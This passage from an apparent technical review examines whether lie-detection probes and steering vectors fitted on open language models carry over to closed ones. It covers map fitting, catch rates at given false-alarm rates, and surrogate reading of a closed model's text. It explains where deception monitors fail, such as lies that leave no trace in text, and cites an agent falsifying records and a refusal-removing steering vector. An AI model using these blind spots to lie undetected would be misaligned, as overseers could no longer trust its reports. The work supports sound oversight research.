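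If only neighbours converge, the auditor can infer even less. Near-perfect overlap would mean that lies which sit among other lies in the open model also do so in the closed model. That might justify a detector that labels a reply by its nearest neighbours, but not one that relies on a single direction. If Shi and colleagues are right that the question of global convergence is open, the auditor has reason to test for a shared direction before assuming one.

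The most helpful evidence for the auditor concerns features directly. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction stands for one attribute, such as "is an animal". When they compared models by these attributes, the similarity was typically higher than when they compared the original vectors. They explain this with a statistical model:

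activation = A (Z ⊙ M) + noise

Here Z is a list of zeros and ones that marks which attributes the input has, and it is the only term that is the same for every model. M gives the strength of each attribute, A is the dictionary of directions, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

If this is right, it supports the argument from universality. An auditor could expect a capable closed model to encode the same attributes as capable open models, which would make claims about its features more plausible. But this wouldn't supply a probe, because the direction for each attribute belongs to A and someone would still have to find it in the closed model. It wouldn't supply a catch rate either, because a monitor's threshold depends on the strengths in M, which also differ between models.

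Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones. Their results suggest that the noise is inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word a hundred times rarer would have ten times the noise. They tested single English words, and extending the pattern to something like an agent hiding a failed test from its user is a guess. If the pattern does extend that far, the features that matter most for safety may be among the least alike across models.

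It is also hard to say what a shared feature represents. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply an old problem from the philosophy of mind. If a state in an animal's brain occurs both when it sees a dog and when it sees a horse in poor light, correlation alone doesn't settle whether the state represents dogs or dogs-and-badly-lit-horses. Two language models could likewise share a state that occurs both when they lie and when they write fiction. Their similarity scores would be high but wouldn't reveal this ambiguity. Landau and Keren think researchers need to look at what the rest of the model does with a state before they say what it represents.

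### How much a run of successes is worth

Many auditors will skip similarity scores and look for the feature in several open models instead. If they find it in all of them, they will conclude that the closed model has it too.

Suppose that a share p of all relevant models have the feature. The probability that n randomly chosen models all have it is pⁿ. A standard 95% lower bound is the value of p at which an unbroken run of successes would happen just 5% of the time:

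pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

This is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which Shi and colleagues use to judge how reliably separate training runs agree.

| Models with the feature | 95% lower bound on the share that have it |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 11 of 11 | 76% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

Finding the feature in three out of three models is therefore compatible with most models lacking it. A single exception also lowers the bound substantially, since 10 of 11 gives only about 64%.

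The bound is cautious and differs from the probability that the next model has the feature. An auditor who initially treated every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely would put that probability at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 80% after three successes and about 92% after eleven. Some readers will find these figures more natural, but they depend on the starting assumption, so auditors should state which kind of figure they report.

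Either way, the arithmetic treats the open models as independent random draws from a population that includes the target. They aren't, so the resulting estimate could be too high or too low.

Shared training data makes open models less independent of each other. If eleven models come from three families, and members of a family always agree, the auditor effectively has three observations and the bound drops from 76% back to 37%. Researchers' shared habits also reduce independence. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that convergence may partly reflect the research community's preferences and the hardware it uses. But the closed model was probably trained on much of the same web text and built by researchers with the same habits, so it may resemble the open models more than a randomly drawn model would.

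Open models distilled from one another, meaning trained on one another's outputs, provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. But if developers distilled some of them from the closed target model, those could be unusually good proxies for it. Outsiders often don't know which models were trained on which other models' outputs.

Undisclosed training methods are harder to reason about, because they could either sharpen or blur a model's internal difference between lies and honest answers. Proprietary data matters too, since Huh and colleagues concede that models with access to fundamentally different information can't converge to the same representation.

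Some experimental evidence suggests that training choices affect whether models agree, though it comes only from small networks. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders, very simple networks that learn to reproduce their input. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs met their criteria for agreement on neighbours or distances, however much data they used. With weight decay, a common setting that discourages large weights, agreement became reliable once each run had 4,096 training examples. Outsiders would not be able to see such a setting in a closed model. In larger image-recognition networks, however, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours without weight decay when trained on 250,000 images, which Shi and colleagues had not predicted. Weight decay may therefore matter less in realistic networks, at least for agreement on neighbours.

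Researchers may also be more likely to publish a feature they found than one they looked for and didn't find. An auditor who relies on published successes should ask how many models researchers tested.

The 76% for eleven successes is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound for a particular closed model. An auditor can make the count more informative by choosing open models from different developers, with different data and training methods, and by reporting the failures. A feature found in all of these models is less likely to depend on one developer's data or training methods, so a twelfth model from a family already in the sample adds very little evidence.

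### A finding in Claude that outsiders sought in open models

The most direct test of universality is to look for the same internal finding in a closed model and in open ones. Outsiders usually can't examine a closed model's internals, but developers sometimes publish results that others can check on open models.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study mainly of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They introduced a technique called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns an activation into a list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activation there alters the model's final-layer activations at the same and later tokens. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J. To read an activation h, they compute

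scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token. The words with the highest scores are the readout.

The readouts often named things that appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. When Claude read fabricated search results, the readouts included "fake" and "injection". Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while Claude was working on a Spanish passage. Claude then said the passage was in French but kept writing in Spanish. When they more broadly suppressed the representations that the readouts had identified, Claude remained fluent but got worse at complex reasoning. They concluded that the model has a small set of representations that it can report and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing.

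Anthropic published responses from outside experts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The response from Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. This is the best evidence so far that part of the account carries over from Claude to a model that another organization trained.

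Hobbyists and independent researchers have also applied the method to open models. *JLence*, a project on the code-sharing site GitHub, reimplements the method and its experiments on four Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. A collection called *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* contains lenses for larger open models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and several versions of Qwen, each fitted on 25 prompts. Anyone can compute the matrix J for any model of this type, so the existence of these lenses is not evidence of universality. The relevant tests are whether the words a lens produces make sense, and whether replacing one concept with another changes the model's answers as it did in Claude.

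In a forum comment, Viswanath describes a small test on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. He split concept vectors into the part that the J-lens can read and the remainder, then added each part to the model's activations. When he added the remainder, the model's responses denied that anything was there, though he found that the addition still affected the model. That fits Anthropic's claim that the model can report what the lens reads and not much else. The comment has had no formal review and covers only one model.

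The match is encouraging for universality, but Anthropic found the structure in Claude first, so outsiders knew what to look for. An auditor has to work in the other direction, using a feature found in open models to predict that it exists in a closed one. The finding also concerns how a model organizes what it can report, which is much more general than whether a particular direction tracks lies about refunds. Even if every part of it had matched, one success out of one would give a lower bound of 5% on the share of internal findings that carry over.

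## Carrying a probe or steering vector from one model to another

When both models are open, researchers can test a transfer from start to finish by fitting a probe on one model, converting it for the other, and comparing it with a probe fitted directly on the second model. In the experiments so far, which mostly involve small models, converted probes rank cases fairly well, but at a realistic false-alarm rate they may catch far fewer cases than the rankings suggest.

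### Fitting the maps

Call the model that supplies the probe A and the model that receives it B. For an auditor, A is the open-weight surrogate and B is the closed target. (The earlier formula for a transferred probe used the letter A for the map. From here on, M stands for a map.)

The researcher collects several thousand neutral texts, such as encyclopedia sentences, and runs each one through both models. These texts need no labels. For each text, the researcher records an activation vector from each model, h_A and h_B, usually at a similar relative depth, and then looks for a matrix M_AB and an offset b_AB such that

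h_B ≈ M_AB h_A + b_AB

If both models have 4,000 numbers per vector, M_AB has 16 million entries, and a plain best fit would partly memorize quirks of the sample. Ridge regression discourages this by penalizing large entries. It chooses M and b to minimize

Σ ‖h_B − M h_A − b‖² + α‖M‖²

The sum runs over the texts, ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The researcher picks the α that gives the best predictions on texts not used in the fit.

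The researcher then swaps the two models and fits a reverse map in the same way:

h_A ≈ M_BA h_B + b_BA

Inverting the forward map instead is usually not an option, because a matrix that maps between vectors of different lengths has no true inverse.

### Why probes and steering vectors need different rules

If a steering vector δ moves model A's activations from h_A to h_A + δ, the corresponding point in model B moves by

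[M_AB(h_A + δ) + b_AB] − [M_AB h_A + b_AB] = M_AB δ

Researchers carry a steering vector to the new model by applying the map without its offset, which cancels. They usually rescale the result to a standard length so that the strength setting keeps its meaning in the new model.

To run model A's probe on model B, the researcher has h_B and needs an estimate of h_A, which the reverse map supplies:

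w_A·h_A ≈ w_A·(M_BA h_B + b_BA) = (M_BAᵀ w_A)·h_B + w_A·b_BA

The converted probe is therefore M_BAᵀ w_A, the transpose of the reverse map times the original probe. The last term is the same for every text, so it shifts every score equally and leaves the AUROC unchanged, but anyone who sets a threshold has to account for the shift.

An example shows why the rules differ. Suppose both models store the same two quantities, but model B stores the first at ten times the scale, so that when model A computes (2, 3), model B computes (20, 3). The forward map multiplies the first coordinate by 10, and the reverse map divides it by 10.

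A probe with weights (1, 1) gives model A's vector, (2, 3), a score of 5. The transpose of the reverse map turns the probe into (0.1, 1), which gives model B's vector, (20, 3), the same score. If the researcher mistakenly applies the forward map to the probe, it becomes (10, 1) and the score is 203, nearly all of it from the first quantity. The forward map is correct for a steering vector, and it turns (1, 1) into (10, 1). Adding 10 in model B raises the first quantity by as much as adding 1 does in model A.

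If the two models' activations differed only by a rotation, both rules would give the same vector, because the transpose of a rotation is its inverse. The choice of rule matters when models also stretch or mix their coordinates differently.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used both rules in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They trained the two maps together, with a penalty for failing to undo each other. Fitting the maps separately by ridge regression is simpler because it has an exact solution.

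### A test on three open models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, transferred both probes and steering vectors between the same three models, using one rule for probes and another for steering vectors. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, which come from different developers and have 8 to 12 billion parameters. Sadeghi and Becker read the activations at one layer in each model, slightly before the halfway point.

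They tested two main concepts. For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions with answers labelled true or false. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, half of them positive. To fit the maps, they used 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each both in full and cut in half, for a total of 12,800 neutral texts. They used another 3,200 texts to choose α.

The best probe and the best steering vector were different directions even within one model. The usual steering vector is the mean difference, the average activation for true answers minus the average for false ones. Suppose this difference is 3 on one coordinate and 1 on another, and that unrelated variation gives the first coordinate a standard deviation of 10 and the second a standard deviation of 0.1. A probe along the mean difference, (3, 1), then mostly picks up noise. Dividing each difference by that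 coordinate's variance gives (0.03, 100), a far better probe because it relies almost entirely on the less noisy second coordinate.

Sadeghi and Becker built a range of directions between these two extremes:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ describes how activations vary among texts with the same label, I is the identity matrix, and a larger λ brings the direction closer to the mean difference. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on their own models, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But for truthfulness, a probe near the best setting steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference. An auditor who plans to both probe and steer should therefore carry a separate vector for each.

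To compare steering vectors fairly, Sadeghi and Becker measured each one at a strength that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same small amount. Otherwise a vector could win just by pushing harder. They then calculated how much of the receiving model's own performance each carried direction kept:

share kept by the probe = (AUROC of carried probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of B's own probe − 0.5)

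share kept by the steering vector = effect of carried vector / effect of B's own vector

| From → to | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
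| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Probes carried from one model to another kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC, and steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect. The probe kept a larger share than the steering vector in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

Before running the evaluation, Sadeghi and Becker decided to count 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak sharing. By that rule, nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive. Of the other three, truthfulness from Llama to Gemma showed strong sharing for the probe and weak sharing for steering, while sentiment from Llama to Qwen and from Gemma to Qwen showed strong sharing for both. Sadeghi and Becker therefore describe the advantage of probes as a tendency.

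The nine inconclusive results all came from steering vectors that fell between 50% and 80%. Every carried probe passed the 80% threshold, so the data are more encouraging for an auditor who only wants to carry a probe than the overall verdict suggests. However, 80% is a round number and doesn't establish how good a monitor needs to be. The twelve comparisons are also far from independent, since each of the three models is in eight of them.

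Using the wrong rule sometimes did serious damage. When Sadeghi and Becker used the steering rule to move probes into Gemma, the probes kept at most 17% of their above-chance AUROC. Steering vectors moved out of Gemma with the probe rule slightly reduced truthfulness. An orthogonal map allows only rotations and reflections, which makes the two rules identical. It transferred probes about as well as the ridge maps in ten comparisons, but did clearly worse with sentiment probes moved into Gemma.

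### What the fit of a map reveals

The maps fitted the concept texts much less well than neutral text. R², the share of the variation in the receiving model's activations that a map predicts on new texts, was 0.48 to 0.70 on neutral text and 0.13 to 0.47 on the TruthfulQA answers and the reviews.

Sadeghi and Becker note that some of the loss in steering may come from the maps rather than from differences between the models. Better maps, perhaps fitted on text closer to the concept, might preserve more of the steering effect.

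A transferred probe can work even when the map between models is poor, because it uses just one direction out of thousands. The truthfulness probe transferred from Qwen to Gemma kept 88% of its above-chance AUROC, although the reverse map it relied on had an R² of only 0.13 on those texts. Presumably, a map could also predict most of the variation in a closed model's activations and still lose a rare feature, since a feature that seldom varies contributes little to R². Auditors should report R² on text like the cases they care about, but a high R² doesn't show that the probe works.

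The angle between a carried vector and the target's own vector does not reliably predict the carried vector's effect either. The sentiment vectors carried into Gemma were no more similar to Gemma's own vector than vectors built from shuffled labels were, yet they had 70% and 72% of its effect. Sadeghi and Becker think this is because most of Gemma's own mean difference lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment.

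They also carried directions for whether a model can answer a factual question, a concept that depends on the model itself. Each model answered each of 4,000 questions six times, and a question counted as unknown if none of the six answers was correct. Carried probes kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance AUROC, and carried steering vectors produced 30% to 79% as many extra "I don't know" answers on uncertain mistakes as the model's own vector did.

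This brings the test somewhat closer to lie detection, because whether a false answer is a lie also depends on what the model knows. But on most questions labelled unknown, the model's main answer was to decline, so the probe may mainly have detected that the model was about to decline.

### When a carried probe is worth having

In the truthfulness experiment, the carried probe was unnecessary. Anyone who can run 12,800 neutral texts through a model can also run the labelled answers through it and fit a probe directly. The directly fitted probe had a higher AUROC than the carried one in every comparison.

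Carrying a probe makes more sense if the labelled behaviour exists only in the open model. Suppose researchers have trained an open model to lie about refunds and fitted a probe to its activations while it lied. They could replay those lies through the closed model, but they would then record its activations as it reads a lie, which might differ from its activations when it tells one. The carried probe was at least fitted to activations from a model that was lying.

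An auditor may also have practical reasons to convert a probe, such as having to keep the labelled cases secret from the company for fear that it would train on them. Since the maps need only neutral text, the auditor could ask the company for activations on that text and convert the probe privately. Running the converted probe would still require the closed model's activations.

### From AUROC to catch rate

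A probe that keeps 85% of its above-chance AUROC may be worse as a monitor, compared with the original, than that figure suggests.

The answer depends on how the scores are distributed. A common simplification is that honest answers and lies both have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′. If a random honest answer and a random lie each have a variance of 1, the difference between their scores has an average of d′ and a variance of 2. The chance that the lie scores higher is therefore

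AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), so d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For a false-alarm rate f, the threshold has to sit Φ⁻¹(1 − f) standard deviations above the honest average, so

catch rate = Φ(d′ − Φ⁻¹(1 − f))

A probe with an AUROC of 0.97 on the model that researchers built it for has a d′ of 1.414 × 1.881, or about 2.66. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.33, so the probe detects Φ(2.66 − 2.33), or about 63%, of lies.

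If a transferred probe keeps 85% of the original's AUROC above chance, its AUROC is 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.47, or about 0.90. Its d′ is then about 1.81, and at the same false-alarm rate it catches Φ(−0.52), or about 30%, of the lies, which is half as many as the original probe catches.

| Share of above-chance AUROC kept | AUROC | Catch rate at 10% false alarms | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.97 | 92% | 63% | 33% |
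| 91% | 0.93 | 78% | 40% | 15% |
| 85% | 0.90 | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| 81% | 0.88 | 65% | 25% | 8% |

The transfer loses a larger share of catches as the limit on false alarms gets stricter. Sadeghi and Becker make a related correction. Measured by d′, their transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of the target's own separation, rather than 81% to 91%, and beat the steering vectors in 9 of 12 comparisons, rather than 11. AUROC understates the loss when the original probe already scores close to 1.

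Real scores may not follow normal distributions. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* had an AUROC of 0.979. At 1% false alarms, the formula gives a catch rate of about 71% for that AUROC, but the benchmark reported 18.9%. Its two rates use different units, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some harmless turns scored far higher than they would under a normal distribution. The table is best read as an illustration of how much information an AUROC can leave out.

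The calculation also assumes that someone resets the threshold on the target. The old threshold may not work even after correcting for the constant term, because regression predictions tend to vary less than the values they predict. If the map halves every score, a lie that would have scored 4 scores 2 and falls below a threshold of 2.5. Someone could reset the false-alarm rate using only unlabelled harmless conversations from the target, but would still need known lies to measure the catch rate.

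### Transfers from small models to larger ones

An auditor's target is usually more capable than the surrogate, and several studies have transferred directions from a smaller model to a larger one. Chen and colleagues tested three pairs of models, each from one family: Pythia with 70 million and 160 million parameters, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma-2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

The first compatibility test stitched the early layers of one model to the later layers of the other. With GPT-2, the combined model predicted text about as well as the smaller model alone. With Gemma-2, stitching the smaller model's early layers to the larger model's later layers produced a model that did worse than either original.

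A linear map from a smaller model to a larger one also can't reach every direction in the larger model's space. Gemma-2 2B's vectors have 2,304 dimensions and Gemma-2 9B's have 3,584, so every vector carried over from the smaller model lies in a subspace of at most 2,304 dimensions. If the larger model represents a distinction only outside that subspace, a linear map can't transfer a probe for it from the smaller model.

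Chen and colleagues transferred probes for eight classification tasks from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one. Most did clearly better than chance without retraining. The probes for programming code and for identifying languages transferred poorly, as they did between the two GPT-2 models.

Their steering experiments had more variable results. They computed vectors that make a model reply in a given language and carried them from Gemma-2 2B to 9B. The carried German vector made 83% of replies come out in German, compared with 85% for the larger model's own vector. For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%, and for Czech, 0% and 55%. For French, they were 69% and 9%, which shows that a model's own vector isn't always a good benchmark.

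Languages that were more common in a sample of English-language web text tended to transfer better. Bangachev and colleagues found that models agree less about rare words. Together, these results suggest a problem for safety monitors, which often look for behaviour that is rare in ordinary text. Chen and colleagues also found that features tied to meaning either transferred well or hardly at all, while those tied to sentence structure transferred more evenly. Deception is presumably a feature tied to meaning, so its transfer would be harder to predict.

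Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, were more optimistic. They proposed that a linear map plus an offset connects any two models with the same tokenizer and training data, and tested this on Gemma-2 2B and 9B. They fitted their maps on ten million tokens of text, with some chat data for the chat models. A vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests had about the same effect on the 9B model whether it came from the 2B model or the 9B model itself, though they averaged only 15 responses at each steering strength. On most of the multiple-choice tests they ran, steering with a carried vector and steering with the model's own vector also had closely correlated effects.

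However, Bello and colleagues added the map's offset to the steering vectors they carried, which the derivation above rules out. Each carried vector therefore included the same extra component, regardless of the concept. The close match with direct steering suggests that this did little harm, but a comparison without the offset would be more convincing. Bello and colleagues leave open whether a 100-million-parameter model could steer a 70-billion-parameter one. They also regard transfer between families as unsolved, largely because different tokenizers split text differently. Sadeghi and Becker avoided the tokenizer problem by comparing only the activations at the last token of each text.

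Oozeer and colleagues (2025) studied the same question independently in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. According to Bello and colleagues, they mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder and reported mixed or negative results for linear maps. They also trained the mapping on the same data that produced the steering vectors. This may help the mapping preserve the concept being tested, so their results are weaker evidence that a general-purpose map would preserve a concept it wasn't fitted for.

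A nonlinear map also complicates the method. The same steering vector can correspond to a different shift at each point in activation space. There is no single converted probe, so the auditor would have to run the whole mapping network on each of the closed model's activation vectors before scoring it.

### Larger models and other methods in 2026

*VERS* (2026) describes a steering direction that shortens a reasoning model's output and makes it express doubt in fewer paragraphs. Ridge maps carried this direction from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to larger Qwen3 models, up to 235 billion parameters, and it worked at every size tested. But these models all belong to one family and share a tokenizer, and the researchers tuned the steering strength separately for each target.

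Reading the larger models worked less well. *VERS* took a component that puts the small model's activations into words and used maps to apply it to models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. The explanations contained only a small signal specific to the larger model. This is a concern for anyone who carries a probe between models. Because both models process the same text, a carried probe may do well by picking up what the text says while missing what is particular to the target, such as an unstated plan to mislead.

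Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested steering on harmful tool calls, such as a request to filter out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. They carried directions from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to related models with 14, 27 and 70 billion, using maps fitted only on harmless tool-use requests. The carried directions changed how often the larger models proposed harmful calls, but the size of the effect varied widely between models and depended on which AI judge labelled the responses. In the 70-billion-parameter model, a direction built from shuffled labels increased harmful calls more than the carried direction did, so it is hard to attribute the whole effect to a shared feature.

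*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) tested whether one Pythia model could use translated activations to pass information to another as the second answered questions that require several steps. It found no useful transfer. Its controls, which would be useful in any transfer experiment, included translations with shuffled pairings and random vectors of the same length. Transferring a steering direction is much less demanding than transferring the full content of a question, so this failure doesn't contradict the successful transfers.

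Some methods carry a probe between models without a ridge map between their activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each text by how similar its activation vector is to those of a fixed set of anchor texts. With 300 anchors, every model yields 300 similarity scores per text, whatever the length of its activation vectors, so a probe trained on one model's scores can run on another's. The anchors come from the probe's own task, so this method doesn't rely on neutral text being representative. *Rift* (2026) used 48 anchors to carry deception probes between model families, but the results were more fragile once the researchers controlled for text length.

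*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses the vectors behind Anthropic's J-lens, each of which represents a word the model is disposed to say. The researchers fitted a rotation between two models using some concepts, then used it to carry steering vectors for other concepts between them. An auditor would need more than a copy of a closed model's activations to do this, because computing the vectors requires measuring how small changes inside the model affect its later layers.

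### What nobody has tested in these studies

None of these studies carried a probe or steering vector to a closed frontier model. The largest target was an open model steered with a vector from its own family, and the best evidence that probes transfer across families comes from models with at most 12 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues' results give some reason to expect transfer to work less well when the models differ widely in capability, though a large open-weight surrogate might narrow that gap.

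The effect of heavy reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful outcomes, is also unclear. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a preliminary run with models trained further by reinforcement learning alone. The original probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002, but the models' activations had hardly changed, so the researchers say the run is not evidence about reinforcement learning in general. The reasoning models in *VERS* are more relevant because developers commonly train such models partly by reinforcement learning. However, that experiment moved a steering direction between related models and did not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

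Long agentic transcripts, in which a model works through many steps with tools, may be the hardest case. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on single sentences and left out the special markers that separate turns in a chat. Chen and colleagues got weak results when they carried over vectors for following formatting instructions, and they suspect that their maps handled these markers badly because ordinary web text doesn't contain them. An agent's transcript contains many of these markers, along with code, error messages and tool output. Bonás and colleagues tested carried directions only on single proposed calls. They ran longer tasks, with real consequences inside a simulation, only on the smaller models and with directions from those same models.

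## Using an open model to read or explain a closed model's text

An auditor who has a closed model's text but not its activations can still run that text through an open model. In surrogate reading, the auditor joins the recorded prompt and the closed model's reply into one text and feeds it to the open model. The open model might have continued the prompt differently, but the auditor ignores its predictions and supplies the closed model's actual next token at each position, which researchers call teacher forcing. Because the whole text already exists, the open model can process it in one pass without generating anything. The auditor then uses a probe to score the open model's activations at the reply's tokens.

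Some methods use attention instead of these activations. Attention is how a language model moves information from one token to another. Each layer has several attention heads, and for every token, each head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it. If a head gives "non-refundable" a weight of 0.7 while the model processes "no", most of what that head passes to "no" comes from "non-refundable".

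### What the text can and cannot reveal

A surrogate reading depends only on the text and the open model's weights. Suppose an airline uses two versions of a closed chatbot. One learned in training that a certain fare can't be refunded, and the other learned nothing about it. Both tell a customer, in the same words, that a ticket at that fare is refundable. Only the first has lied, but the open model computes the same activations and the same score for both.

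The closed model's activations also depend only on its weights, which hold whatever it learned in training, and the text it processes, which includes any system prompt and hidden reasoning. The auditor usually doesn't have the weights, the system prompt or the hidden reasoning. Surrogate reading therefore measures what the visible text conveys to another model, and it can't detect a state of the closed model that left no trace in that text.

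This limits how well any lie detector of this kind can perform. Suppose half of a closed model's lies contain a cue that makes them score above every honest answer, while the other half score like honest answers. The AUROC is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and at a false-alarm rate of 1% the detector catches about half the lies. A better surrogate might find subtler cues and raise both figures, but it can't separate cases that differ only in something the text doesn't contain.

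If the prompt includes the fare rules, the surrogate has much more evidence to use, because the reply contradicts those rules. A probe could then flag the reply as false, although it still couldn't distinguish a lie from a mistake.

### Checking a reply against its source

Most of the evidence for surrogate reading comes from this easier case. Researchers give a model documents and a task, then look for hallucinations, which here means statements the documents don't support. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) argues that an outside model can find these because hallucination depends on how well an answer matches its source, not only on which model wrote it.

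In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained linear probes on the middle-layer activations of four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used RAGTruth, a collection of replies from six models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, in which people had marked the unsupported passages. On 2,700 test replies, the probes had AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. Leaving one of the six models out of the training data lowered the AUROC by about 0.02, so the probes didn't depend much on having seen a particular model's writing.

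The same open models did far worse when the researchers asked them whether a reply contained anything unsupported, with AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728. An auditor who already has an open model can therefore detect unsupported content much better by reading the model's activations than by asking for its verdict.

These probes work less well as monitors for models that seldom hallucinate. F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of true cases caught, was at best 0.763 over all six models. It was about 0.40 on the two that hallucinated in roughly 10% of replies. Part of the drop occurs because a larger share of alarms are false when hallucinations are rarer. If a monitor catches 80% of replies with hallucinations and falsely flags 15% of the rest, about 74% of its alarms are correct when 35% of replies contain a hallucination, but only about 37% are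 when 10% do. Current closed models presumably hallucinate less than those in RAGTruth, many of which were small, so the lower F1 is probably the better guide to how well the probes would work on them.

Singh and colleagues combined eighteen kinds of measurement, mostly from the open model's attention and other internals. Their two best readers both had an AUROC of 0.849 on GPT-4's replies, slightly better than on any of the open models' replies. Reader size made little difference between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. On a collection they had not trained on, however, AUROCs fell to 0.733–0.768, and six to nine of the measurements pointed the opposite way from before. They blame the length of the source documents, which they had cut to 1,200 characters in training and which averaged about 3,000 in the new collection. An auditor who trains on short customer chats and then reads long agent transcripts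 could have the same problem.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested, with five models, whether a probe on the generating model's own activations does better than one on another model's. Probes reading another model's output typically came within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC of their performance on their own model's output. In *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), a smaller outside model located the start of hallucinations at least as well as Mistral 7B's own internals did, scoring 0.242 against 0.221.

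This supports surrogate reading, but it also suggests that the probes mostly used information in the text, even when they ran on the model that wrote it. It provides little evidence about whether a surrogate could detect a lie that reads exactly like an honest answer. The surrogate readings of Gemini in *AgentDecept* ranked falsified records well, perhaps because an agent's record often contains the tool results that its false report contradicts.

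### Sightline and the parts of a prompt that a reply uses

In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used surrogate reading to find out which parts of a prompt influence a reply. Many programs build prompts by filling placeholders in a template. An airline's program might insert a customer's question, the fare rules and the customer's postcode. A security tool needs to know which of these affected the reply, for instance because one came from an untrusted web page.

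For a placeholder S, Sightline adds up the attention that one head gives to the placeholder's tokens while the model predicts token t of the reply:

m_t(S) = Σ a_ti, summed over the tokens i in S

Here a_ti is the weight on token i. If the placeholder has three tokens with weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the sum is 0.35. For every head, Sightline records the average and peak of this sum over the reply, and the placeholder's share of the head's attention to the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, this gives 3,456 numbers per placeholder. A logistic regression trained on labelled examples turns them into one score. The training is necessary because a head can attend heavily to a token and pass on nothing that changes the reply.

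Xu and colleagues tested how the method would work on closed models by treating four small open models as if they were closed. Each model read the others' recorded calls, using a regression and threshold fitted only to its own output. The test set had about 4,900 placeholders per model, from 2,103 groups of related software projects held out from training. Three large language models from different companies supplied the labels by reading the prompts and replies.

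The table gives Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for used and unused placeholders, on a scale of 0 to 100. A classifier that labeled every placeholder as used would score about 47.

| Model that reads | Qwen3-8B's calls | Granite's calls | Gemma's calls | Nemotron's calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.0 | 84.9 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 85.2 | 84.1 | 84.5 | 83.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 85.7 | 85.4 | 86.7 | 84.3 |
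| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.5 | 81.1 |

Across the twelve pairs of different models, the surrogate's score ranged from 4.2 points below to 3.2 points above the generating model's score for reading its own calls. With Qwen as the reader, surrogate reading beat a simple search for text shared between placeholder and reply by 14.3 to 15.5 points. Qwen's regression did not improve when trained on labels from the models treated as closed. The other three models all read Nemotron's calls better than Nemotron did, probably because only 4 of its 42 layers use attention.

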